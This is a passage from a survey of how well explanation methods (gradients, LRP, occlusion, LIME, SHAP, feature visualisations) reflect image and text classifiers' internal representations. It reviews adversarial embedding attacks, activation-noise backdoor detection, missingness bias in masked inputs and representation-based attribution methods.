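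When they used ImageBind as a classifier without modifying it, the predicted class again followed the embedding, and a picture of a cat with a panda's embedding was classified as a panda. They conclude more broadly that any system built on these embeddings will treat the two pictures alike, whatever head it uses. This is right for heads whose outputs change smoothly between nearby embeddings, and it is a reason to study the encoder separately from any one classifier.

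### Attacks on the label alone

An ordinary adversarial attack aims to change the label and does not constrain the representation. Sabour and colleagues found that images made this way were less typical of their assigned class, with representations that were not close even to their nearest neighbours. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019) gives a better idea of where the representations of such images end up. It uses a network that can identify a face in two ways. A classification head can choose among 500 people, or the system can compare the representations of two faces and accept them as the same person if their cosine similarity is above 0.448.

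They altered photographs either to change the head's answer, using a strong method known as the Carlini–Wagner attack, or to match the representation of another person's face in the manner of Sabour and colleagues. A targeted attack aims for one particular new identity, while an untargeted one stops as soon as the identity is wrong. They then compared the altered photographs with other photographs of the new identity and of the original person. Here are the shares of pairs that the system would accept, with the shares before the attack in brackets and a pixel limit of 5 for the representation attacks:

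| Attack | Accepted as the new identity | Still accepted as the original person |
|---|---|---|
| On the label, untargeted | 9.3% (8.0%) | 93.8% (96.0%) |
| On the label, targeted | 34.9% (50.5%) | 82.9% (96.0%) |
| On the representation, untargeted | 81.5% (19.9%) | 90.1% (95.9%) |
| On the representation, targeted | 92.8% (4.0%) | 81.1% (94.6%) |

The first row is close to a mismatch in which only the label changes. The head output a different identity, but the representation still matched the original person's in almost all pairs and hardly ever matched the new identity's.

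The other rows are harder to interpret. Before the targeted label attack, the system already accepted a suspiciously high half of the pairs of different people, and Massoli and colleagues call this attack's behaviour unpredictable here. In the last row, most pairs passed as the new identity and most also passed as the original person, which shows that a similarity threshold doesn't divide the space into exclusive regions. A nearest-mean rule would have assigned each image to only one identity. Massoli and colleagues did find that label attacks left representations farther from the mean of the newly assigned class than representation attacks did, but that doesn't mean the images were nearer to the original class's mean.

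### Noise inside the network

All of these experiments change the input. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, instead leave the input and the weights alone and add random noise to the activations. Wherever the network has an activation function, the method takes its output $a_\ell$ and passes on a noisy version of it,

$$\tilde a_\ell = a_\ell + \sigma\,\xi_\ell ,$$

where each entry of $\xi_\ell$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. It repeats this 1,000 times for each image (100 times on ImageNet) and counts how often the network predicts each class.

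Their case for doing this is that changes to the input can reach only part of activation space. If a small change $\varepsilon$ to the input moves the activations at layer $\ell$ by $\Delta_\ell$, then

$$\Delta_\ell \approx J_\ell(x)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $J_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives of those activations with respect to the pixels. The movement has to lie in the space that the columns of $J_\ell$ span. Noise in the input is therefore a restricted form of noise in the activations.

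How restrictive this is depends on the layer. In CaffeNet, an image has 154,587 values and the second convolutional layer has 186,624, so there are at least 32,037 independent directions in which small input changes cannot move that layer's activations. FC7 has only 4,096 coordinates, so counting dimensions does not rule out any directions there, though moving along some of them may still require impractically large pixel changes. The argument is strongest in wide early layers and weaker at the last layer, where class regions are usually defined.

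For their main experiment, Ren and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training data. They picked two classes at random, deleted every image of one, and replaced them with a random half of the images from the other. If the classes were "dog" and "truck", both labels would apply to pictures of dogs, and nothing in a picture would indicate which label it had. They reasoned that a method which explores the representation properly should move predictions from one of these classes to the other as the noise grows. When they added noise to the activations, the probability of the second label rose steadily for images from the first class, but they saw no consistent shift with noise in the pixels or weights.

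This is good evidence that the two kinds of noise can give different impressions of which classes are neighbours inside a network, but weaker evidence about what can be reached by changing the input. The comparison used random pixel noise, which alters a picture crudely and, when heavy, tends to push a network towards a single dominant class whatever the picture was. An optimised change to the pixels might well have moved the predictions from one label to the other. Ren and colleagues also infer the arrangement of the two classes from how the data were made and how the predictions shifted, without reporting distances between the classes' representations. None of these cases is a mismatch, because the label changes whenever the method detects anything.

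In a second experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of random labels, which breaks up the regions that the classes occupy. They defined an image's escape noise as the smallest $\sigma$ at which the network gives its usual prediction in no more than half the runs. Average escape noise fell steadily as the share of random labels grew, both here and in two other combinations of dataset and architecture. Input noise and weight noise showed no consistent trend. Escape noise also stayed roughly level during training while the network's average confidence rose, so it isn't just another measure of the softmax probability.

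For a different purpose input noise did just as well. Some training images are typical of their class, and others are oddities that a network gets right only if it has memorised them. Researchers usually measure this by training many networks with and without the image. Escape noise tracked such scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 using a single network, but the stability of predictions under plain pixel noise tracked them too. Somebody who only wants to find unusual training images has little reason to open up the network. (One of the illustrations is an atypical horse whose prediction drifts to "bird" and "airplane". Ren and colleagues call these related classes, which is generous.)

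A serious objection to activation noise follows from its proponents' own argument. If the noise reaches states that no altered input can reach, it also creates states that no input produces. This certainly happens in networks with ReLU activations, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and adding Gaussian noise to a zero gives a negative number half the time. The next layer then receives a vector that no photograph could produce. The network's response to such vectors may depend on parts of its function that training never constrained, as may its response to a photograph with a grey square.

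Very strong noise takes this to its limit. Ren and colleagues prove that the activations can be written as

$$\tilde a_\ell = \sigma v_\ell + r_\ell(x;\sigma),$$

where $v_\ell$ depends on the weights and the noise but not on the input, and the size of $r_\ell$ stays below a fixed bound. As $\sigma$ grows, the first term swamps the second and the prediction no longer depends on the image. What remains is a distribution over classes that is characteristic of the network. They used it to look for backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding training images that carry a trigger pattern and a false label. Across five kinds of attack, backdoored convolutional networks predicted the attacker's chosen class in nearly every noisy run, while clean networks spread their predictions over many classes. In a vision transformer the effect was weaker and partly disappeared at higher noise. So artificial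 states can reveal something real about a network, but what they reveal here concerns the network as a whole and not its representation of any particular image.

### Tests with a known answer

Explanations are hard to judge because nobody knows independently what a trained network relies on. To avoid this problem, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they did know. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The order of the blocks is random.

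Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the input gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They call it feature leakage when the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their informative features.

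A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose one of five input positions holds $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, the others hold zero, and the network computes $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the gradient is 1 at every position, while occlusion with zeros gives the third position a score of 1 and the others 0. Both describe $f$ correctly. The gradient measures how the output would change if a signal appeared at a position, and occlusion measures how it changes when the existing content is removed. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. They show that one such network separates the classes with the largest possible margin and has gradients of equal size in every block that could hold the signal and zero gradients in blocks that never do.

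The BlockMNIST experiments therefore suggest that a gradient map should not be read as a map of the evidence in one image. They don't show that the gradients misdescribe the output. Shah and colleagues did not examine what the networks represented, and the null block might well have affected the representation.

The problem also occurs with natural images. Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, keeping only the pixels with the largest or smallest gradients. When they kept less than 40% of the pixels, the new networks did better with the small-gradient ones. On a dataset of house numbers, with a simpler network, the large-gradient pixels worked better. They also worked better on all the datasets when the gradients came from networks trained to resist adversarial changes, and in BlockMNIST those networks' gradients highlighted only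 the digit. The reliability of a gradient map therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the method.

Another test randomises a network's weights from the last layer backwards and checks whether the explanation changes. Randomising the weights ruins the predictions, so a map that explains them should change too. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran this test on two standard image classifiers with 200 ImageNet photographs. The maps hardly changed for a family of methods that send a score backwards through the layers under modified rules, including Guided Backpropagation and the most common versions of LRP.

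They also explained why. Some of these rules pass on only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the score by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every vector in the same direction. Five layers with the same small matrix already come very close:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}^5 \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.5002 & 0.4998\\ 0.4998 & 0.5002\end{pmatrix}.$$

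The result is about (0.5, 0.5) whether all the relevance starts on one unit or on the other. LRP therefore produced nearly the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in a photograph of a cat and a dog. Of the modified methods tested, only DeepLIFT avoided this fault, because its rules let positive and negative contributions mix. Gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP do not have it either.

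LRP uses the network's internal layers, so it might describe the representation even where it fails to describe the output. Randomising only the last layer cannot test this, because the representation stays the same and a map faithful to it should too. But Sixt and colleagues also randomised convolutional layers, which changes the representation, and the maps still barely changed. Such maps are faithful to neither the output nor the representation. They mostly reflect the early layers and the edges in the picture.

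### Different routes to the same class

In the examples so far, the interesting differences were at one layer. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) followed two kinds of image through a whole network, one of them feature visualisations. A feature visualisation is an image optimised, usually from random noise, to make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. These images are often suggestive, and people use them to decide what a unit detects.

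Geirhos and colleagues took an unmodified Inception-V1 network and made a visualisation for each class score. If a crocodile visualisation shows how the network recognises crocodiles, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers leading to the class score as photographs of crocodiles do. They computed the rank correlation between the two sets of activations at every layer, then rescaled it so that 1 corresponds to the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 to the similarity between photographs of different classes.

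The rescaled similarity was near zero through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, photographs of crocodiles were no more similar to the crocodile visualisation than to photographs of flowers or pizza. The network can therefore reach a strong response for the same class through quite different intermediate representations. The early-layer values may be misleading, however. If photographs of one class resemble each other there only slightly more than photographs of different classes do, the two ends of the scale are close together and small differences look big. The visualisations are also off-distribution inputs. Because similarity rises in the last layers, the study doesn't establish a mismatch near the head.

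Geirhos and colleagues then exploited the difference between photographs and visualisations by adding a small circuit to the network. One of its units distinguished the two with 99.49% accuracy on test images, and the circuit passed on the original response to photographs but replaced the response to visualisations. This let them make the visualisations show whatever they wanted, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, they added filters that do not respond to natural images instead of using a detector. These filters made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy. Ordinary networks also have unresponsive units. In three standard ResNets, between 2.3% and 4.4% of the units never responded to any image in the ImageNet training set.

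A theorem accompanies these experiments. It considers someone who knows the inputs at which a function $f$ takes its highest and lowest values, along with those two values, and who wants to predict $f$ elsewhere. Guessing the midpoint everywhere is never wrong by more than $\tfrac12(f_{\max} - f_{\min})$. The theorem states that no other way $D$ of turning this information into predictions has a better guarantee. For every network $f$ there is another network $f'$ with the same extreme points and values, for which

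$$\sup_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \ge \tfrac12\,(f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}).$$

This remains true even if one knows that the network came from ordinary training, or that the function is piecewise linear or monotonic. A second theorem shows that there is no guarantee of telling even whether $f(x)$ is nearer its maximum or its minimum. But the guarantees concern the worst input, so a visualisation could mislead badly about some strange input and still be a fair guide to most photographs. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't regard the technique as a dead end.

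Kumar and colleagues (2025) take the comparison further with a pair of skull networks that also have the same inputs and differ only in their hidden layers.

### Possibility and frequency

One constructed case is enough to refute a general rule. Sabour and colleagues showed that images that look alike need not have similar representations, and the BlockMNIST experiments showed that large gradients do not always mark informative pixels. But the percentages in these papers are success rates for a search procedure on material the researchers chose. The finding that 95% of constructed images took the guide's label therefore does not estimate how many altered photographs in general would change class.

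Measurements by Salman and colleagues suggest how unrepresentative an optimised change can be. They estimated how fast an image's embedding changes when the pixels move in a given direction. The embedding changed about a hundred times as fast along the directions their search followed as along random ones, and ten thousand times as fast as along directions in which it is locally constant. With 150,528 pixel values and 1,024 embedding coordinates, at least 149,504 independent directions have no first-order effect on the embedding, so a small random change to the pixels will usually affect it very little.

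Representations can move even when nobody attacks them. The text that Wani and colleagues (2026) pasted onto pictures moved representations a long way without any optimisation. A grey square is a large, non-random change to a whole patch of pixels, so the estimates from tiny steps don't carry over to it. A failed search for an attack doesn't prove safety either, because a better optimiser might find one.

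To estimate how often mismatches occur, researchers would need a different kind of study. They would have to choose inputs without regard to their representations, fix a rule for the class regions in advance, and count how often an input's representation falls in the region of a class other than the predicted one. For explanation methods, the relevant inputs are the altered copies that occlusion, LIME and SHAP feed to the network.

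## Audits of the altered inputs that explanation methods use

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all depend on the network's output for copies of an input with parts removed. A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so the methods fill the gaps with black, grey, noise or blur. Few training photographs contain black squares, so the altered copies are off-distribution, and training has done little to determine how the network responds to them. Deleting words causes a similar problem, since "the plot was thin" may become "plot thin".

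An explanation then mixes the effect of losing the content with the effect of gaining a mask. Suppose an image has $M$ patches. Patch $i$ adds $e_i$ to the class score while it is visible, and every masked patch lowers the score by $c$, whatever it covered. With $z'_i = 1$ for a visible patch and 0 for a masked one,

$$f = s + \sum_i e_i z'_i - c\sum_i (1 - z'_i) = (s - cM) + \sum_i (e_i + c)\,z'_i .$$

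LIME would give patch $i$ the weight $e_i + c$, so a patch irrelevant to the class would still score $c$. The patches would be ranked correctly, but only because the penalty is the same for all of them. In practice the penalty can vary, because a black square changes hardly any pixels over a night sky and all of them over snow.

Masking pixels can have a large effect on a network's prediction beyond the effect of removing information. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) gives examples in which deleting or blurring randomly chosen pixels changed the prediction although most of the picture was still visible. Pixel flipping, a common test of explanations, masks pixels in order of their explanation scores, highest first, and tracks how fast the class score falls. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*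 (2022) found that both the lost information and the unnatural look of isolated pixels contributed to the fall.

### Masked photographs

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named the problem missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, removed some of them, and compared two classifiers of similar size. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they blacked out the removed patches. ViT-S, a vision transformer, turns each patch into a separate token, so they could leave out the tokens of the removed patches.

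As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet's predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled an image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. "Crossword puzzle" is a plausible label for a picture covered in black squares. The transformer labelled the same image "flatworm" or "sea slug", and its predictions over the whole set stayed spread evenly across the classes. Jain and colleagues also measured how close in meaning each new label was to the old one. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to the old ones, while the transformer's remained related.

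Lost information can't explain most of the changes in the ResNet's predictions. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, but the transformer usually kept its prediction with the same patches missing, so the remaining patches must have contained enough information for a network to use. The saliency ranking came from a ResNet's saliency map, which is only a rough guide to where the evidence lies.

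The comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. The transformer was still much less biased than the ResNet, though dropping tokens worked better. Other fill colours made little difference to the ResNet. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but it didn't really remove the content, because a person could still roughly recognise an image that was blurred all over.

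They then used LIME to explain each prediction with eight different fill colours, and compared the highest-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would. The transformer's rankings agreed perfectly, but this was guaranteed because dropping tokens involves no colour, so it doesn't show that the rankings were right.

A second test removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. It compared four rankings for each network: LIME's ranking for that network, its ranking for the same architecture trained from another random seed, its ranking for the other architecture, and a random ranking. On the ResNet, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, the network's own ranking changed predictions most often, and the ranking from the other seed came second.

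Jain and colleagues conclude that LIME's explanations of the ResNet are indistinguishable from random ones. That is true on this test, but the test, like LIME, blacks out patches. If blacking out almost any set of patches changes the prediction, even a perfect explanation would score about the same as a random one. LIME's scores might also be faithful to the output, correctly describing how the ResNet responds to black patches, but still mislead a reader who took them to measure the importance of the patches' original content.

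Retraining the ResNet with half the patches blacked out at random removed much of the bias, and the network's own LIME ranking then performed best. But the retrained ResNet is a different network, so findings about it may not apply to the original.

### Scans that drift towards "healthy"

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found missingness bias in medical data. In one brain scan, a vision transformer correctly predicted "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Transformers can therefore show this bias, at least when the missing patches are black. The shift towards "healthy" also appeared across the dataset, and it persisted when they spared the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

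That last check is important because "healthy", unlike any ImageNet class, means roughly "nothing here". If a mask hides the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, and a good classifier should give it more often as the mask covers more of the scan. Only errors on scans where the tumour is still visible are clearly due to the mask.

Their measure of bias doesn't separate the two cases. It compares the share $q_c$ of clean inputs that the network assigns to class $c$ with the share $q'_c$ of masked inputs:

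$$B = \sum_c q'_c \ln\frac{q'_c}{q_c}.$$

With two classes, a shift from 50:50 to 80:20 gives $B = 0.19$. But if masking changed the prediction for every tumour scan to "healthy" and for an equal number of healthy scans to "tumour", $B$ would be zero.

The proposed correction, MCal, adjusts the network's logits $s$ to $Ws + b$ without changing the network itself. Sridhar and colleagues choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected predictions for masked inputs match the network's predictions for the clean ones. For the brain scans, which have four classes, this requires fitting only 20 numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The best version uses a separate correction for each fraction of the input that is masked.

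On one of three sets of medical images, MCal reduced $B$ from 0.170 to 0.009. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, left it at 0.165, as expected, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest. On one of three tabular datasets, MCal reduced $B$ from 0.102 to 0.00002. Retraining on masked inputs did better than MCal on the brain scans, reducing $B$ to 0.0007, and it usually did better than a single correction for all fractions.

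The explanations also improved. On the brain scans, the corrected model kept more of its confidence when given only the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. LIME also gave less weight to patches at the border, where tumours seldom lie. The classifier's accuracy did not fall. However, these explanations describe the network together with its correction, so they are only appropriate if people use the corrected version.

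Sridhar and colleagues go further and call the bias a "superficial artifact" of the output, as opposed to a deep flaw in the representation. Their evidence doesn't reach that far. Where the original head is linear, with weights $W_h$ and biases $b_h$, correcting its logits amounts to putting a new linear head on the same representation:

$$W(W_h h + b_h) + b = (WW_h)\,h + (Wb_h + b).$$

The correction can work whenever the logits still separate masked tumours from masked healthy scans, wherever both groups have moved.

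In the two-class worked example, suppose masking shifts every representation by (−3, 3, 4). An image at A's mean, (4, 0, 0), moves to (1, 3, 4), and its logits become 2 for A and 3 for B. Adding 6 to A's logit and subtracting 3 from B's restores the original logits of every image, so all the predictions are right again. But the representation is still at (1, 3, 4), which is 2.45 from B's mean and 5.83 from A's. The correction has fixed the label but created a prediction-representation mismatch. Sridhar and colleagues recorded only outputs, so their results are compatible with both this case and one in which masking never moved the scans out of their class region.

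### Text models and the random seed

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find the usual objection to masked inputs unconvincing for a single trained model. The objection is that one can't tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. They argue that if the model's confidence falls when features are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the fall, and that asking how the model would have responded if masked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

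Their own argument starts from readers' expectation that a word's score reflects what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and explains each prediction by replacing the word with a special placeholder token. Every altered input is then the same lone placeholder, and every explanation uses the model's response to it. The training data never contained that input, so the response depends largely on the model's prior, the random seed and other training settings.

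Suppose the model gives "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If it gives the placeholder 0.5, "dreadful" scores 0.45. If a model trained with another random seed gives the placeholder 0.9, the same word scores 0.05. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they convey something other than what people expect. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two models give different outputs for the placeholder.

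Hase and colleagues' remedy was counterfactual training. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, but accuracy on inputs with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

They also compared five ways of removing a word. For models with ordinary training, the best were hiding the word from the model's attention and replacing it with the placeholder. Deleting the word or setting its vector to zero was often worse. The most realistic option, averaging the model's predictions over words that a language model considers plausible, was regularly more than ten points below the best. Counterfactual training almost erased the differences between the other four methods. (Averaging was too expensive to include.)

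This comparison uses accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered inputs were. That works for the placeholder and the zero vector, which add no meaning of their own. But a plausible substitute word can change the sentence's meaning, so a different prediction may be correct. The poor result for averaging is therefore weak evidence that its inputs were off-distribution.

Counterfactual training also changed how easy the models were to explain. Hase and colleagues used a random search to find a few words that would preserve a model's confidence on SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences are logically related. Compared with the full input, the chosen words raised confidence by 1.5 points in the ordinary models but lowered it by 15.4 points in the counterfactually trained ones. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the shortened inputs being unfamiliar to the ordinary models,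 which makes it easier to find words that push their confidence to an extreme. They advise against preferring ordinary models on the grounds that they seem easier to explain.

### Keeping the altered inputs realistic

Other researchers leave the network unchanged and try to make the altered inputs more realistic. Sarpong and Commey describe Prediction Difference Analysis, which averages the network's predictions over the contents a patch might have, given the rest of the image. This requires a model of how likely those contents are.

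Vu, Mai and Thai (2022), in *EMaP*, assume that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Their method estimates a flat approximation to that surface near an input $x$ and removes the part of the random noise that lies along it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{noise} - \mathrm{Proj}(\text{noise}).$$

Moving points off the surface helps protect the shape of the data because moves at right angles to the line between two points barely change the distance between them. If two points are 1 apart and each moves 0.01 directly away from the other, the distance becomes 1.02. If they instead move 0.01 in opposite directions at right angles to the line between them, it becomes about 1.0002. Vu and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this for small moves, and in their experiments noise perpendicular to the surface distorted real datasets less than noise along it.

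With these alterations, LIME was better at finding the words that a simple sentiment classifier was known to use. A detector trained to recognise altered inputs was also less able to recognise these. This could help prevent a dishonest developer from using such a detector to run a harmless model on the explanation method's inputs and a biased one on everyone else's.

The image results are harder to assess. LIME's scores improved on pictures of clothing but not clearly on handwritten digits, and one of the measures erased the top 20% of pixels, which brings back the off-distribution problem. EMaP also never removes anything. It adds noise with a radius of 0.0001 to images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, so it tests how the output varies close to real examples, not what would happen if a feature were absent.

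For text, a language model can fill the gaps. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, fix which words to keep and have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write replacements for the rest. Half of the 20 altered sentences should keep the predicted label and half should change it. LLiMe, an earlier method, let a language model paraphrase freely, which can change the vocabulary, syntax and tone at once. Mihaila and colleagues compared how well each method ranked the words that human annotators had marked as important. A value of 0.5 is what random ranking would achieve, and 1 is perfect agreement:

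| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scored highest on every dataset, but the test set had only 150 sentences, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. When GPT-4.1 wrote the altered sentences, LIME-LLM's score on hate speech fell to 0.550, below that of integrated gradients.

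Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, and a classifier may well rely on words that no annotator would choose. LIME-LLM also has a built-in advantage on this measure. To change the label, it tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and prompts a language model to write text with the opposite label. The explanation may therefore partly reflect what the language model learned about sentiment.

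Cohen and colleagues test existing explanations of images by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the patches that an explanation ranks highest, so that they show the classifier's second-choice class. The explanation earns credit only if the prediction changes to that class. They weight the credit by whether the evidence for the new class lies in the repainted area or where the explanation had already found evidence for it.

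They judged the test by how far it separated real explanations from random ones, adjusting for the range of each test's scores. For ResNet-50, the new test's separation was 0.49, compared with 0.26 for deleting pixels and 0.43 for blurring them. For VGG it was 0.55, compared with 0.18 and 0.42. For a vision transformer, blurring did slightly better, at 0.59 against 0.57. The tests also favoured different explanation methods on convolutional networks. The older tests favoured SmoothGrad, whose maps are scattered over the image, while the new one favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad.

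Some of this may be due to the image generator's abilities. Cohen and colleagues repaint whole patches because Stable Diffusion handles scattered pixels poorly. It may also draw a convincing animal more reliably in one compact area than in many separate patches, which would favour compact maps over random ones even if they were no more faithful. The method also works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which for ResNet-50 meant 661 of the 1,000.

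Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that inpainted content can look realistic and still be unfamiliar to a network. They add that inpainting introduces new features when the aim is to remove old ones. If the repainted patch shows a panda, for example, the test measures how the network responds to a panda.

### Where the altered inputs lie in representation space

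Jain, Sridhar, Hase, Cohen and their colleagues recorded predicted classes, probabilities and the scores of explanations. Mihaila and colleagues compared explanations with human judgements, and the surface in EMaP lies in the input space. None of this shows which class region, if any, an altered input's representation falls in. The representation of the flatworm that the ResNet labelled a crossword puzzle may have been among the crossword puzzles, among the flatworms or far from every class. The representations of masked copies that kept their label may also have moved.

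*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) measured representations of blurred and occluded images. The embedding kept its direction under moderate changes but lost it under extreme ones, at about the point where classification accuracy broke down. This suggests that outputs and representations often deteriorate together. But the paper compared the altered image's embedding with the clean image's, so it doesn't show which class's examples were nearby. Masked autoencoders also learn by reconstructing images with many patches hidden, so images with missing patches are more like their training inputs than like an ordinary classifier's.

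Qiu and colleagues came closest to locating the copies that explanation methods use. They give each masked image an inlier score, based on the cosine similarity between its representation and the head's weight vector for each class, which they treat as the centre of that class. If $\kappa$ is the largest of these similarities, the score is

$$\frac{\kappa_{\text{masked}} - \kappa_{\text{grey}}}{\kappa_{\text{original}} - \kappa_{\text{grey}}},$$

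limited to values between 0 and 1, where "grey" is the image with every pixel covered. If $\kappa$ is 0.8 for the original, 0.3 for the grey image and 0.55 for the masked one, the score is 0.5. They multiply the network's output for each masked image by its score, so that unfamiliar copies count for less in occlusion, LIME and a similar method called RISE. They report that this improved the explanations, both on computational measures and in a user study.

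However, the score can't reveal a mismatch between prediction and representation. It records the largest similarity but not the class it belongs to, so a masked image of a dog could score as well when its representation is closest to the crossword puzzle class as when it is closest to the dog class. The representations also come from a separately trained detector. That detector's logits are these similarities divided by a common positive factor, so the class with the largest similarity is always the predicted class.

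## Experiments that score input changes by the representation

The encoder already computes a representation of every altered input that an explanation method feeds to the network. The obvious fix is to keep the masks or word deletions and replace $f$, the number being explained, with something computed from the representation.

### Deleting words and counting neighbours

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, did this for text. They started from leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and scores word $i$ by the fall in confidence,

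$$g_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{-i}),$$

where $y$ is the predicted class and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. They then replaced the probability $p_y$ with neighbour agreement. For each text, they found the 75 nearest training examples at each of several layers and took the share that belonged to class $y$. (The class they stored for a training example was the network's own prediction for it.) The neighbours also chose $y$, in a procedure called deep k-nearest neighbours, so the softmax head played no part.

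They tested this on six tasks: sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in customer reviews, topic classification, opinion polarity, telling subjective from objective sentences, and classifying the sentence pairs in SNLI. Replacing the head with neighbours never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points.

The word scores changed much more. In film-review sentences averaging about 20 words, leave-one-out highlighted an average of 5.8 words when it used confidence and 3.7 when it used neighbour agreement, while a gradient method highlighted 5.3. In the sentence "Schweiger is talented and terribly charismatic", both confidence-based methods gave "terribly" a negative score, as if it counted against a positive review, but neighbour agreement gave it no importance. To check whether this was an isolated case, Wallace and colleagues put "terribly" in front of words such as "awesome" in 66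 positive examples and ranked the words from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 with gradients, 1.7 with confidence and 7.9 with neighbour agreement.

They take this as a failure of the confidence-based methods, which ignore the word's meaning in context. But if deleting "terribly" raises the network's confidence, a negative score is faithful to the output. The network may have represented the phrase as praise while its head still lowered the confidence because the word usually signals a bad review. One would need both scores to see this.

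Some of the difference may also come from the measures. Neighbour agreement can't rise above 1, and it stays there as long as all the neighbours share the predicted class, so many deletions can score exactly zero. Confidence nearly always changes a little. Wallace and colleagues divided each word's score by the sentence's total and highlighted words above 5%, which can magnify tiny changes. If each of 18 words lowers confidence by 0.001, all 18 pass the threshold. Highlighting fewer words is therefore weak evidence of a better explanation. Neighbour agreement also missed relevant words when a review expressed its opinion in several ways, because deleting any one of them left the neighbours unchanged. Sometimes no word received a significant score.

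The SNLI results are more persuasive, because earlier studies had identified words that give away the answer. "Sleeping", for example, is common in sentences that contradict their partner. Neighbour agreement ranked 14 of 15 such words higher than confidence did, and both always ranked "nobody" first. "Tall" had an average rank of 1.1 with neighbour agreement and 2.6 with confidence, while "no" averaged 2.5 and 5.7. This evidence is still indirect, because it was not known how much these networks relied on each word.

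The neighbours supply both the prediction and the score, so the experiment can't reveal a mismatch between the representation and the original head. To look for one, $y$ would have to be the head's prediction. If covering a patch moved the worked example's representation to (4, 1, 6), B's mean would then be nearer than A's, so agreement with the head's label A would probably fall, but confidence would stay exactly the same.

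### Random masks and similarity

RELAX applies the same idea to images and needs no labels. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, hide random parts of an image and compare the representation $\bar h_n$ of each masked copy with the original $h$. The importance of pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\bar R_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\langle h, \bar h_n\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert \bar h_n\rVert}\,M_{ij}(n),$$

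where $M_{ij}(n)$ is 1 if mask $n$ leaves the pixel visible, 0 if it hides it, and in between at the soft edges of the mask. A pixel scores highly if the representation tends to stay close to the original whenever the pixel is visible.

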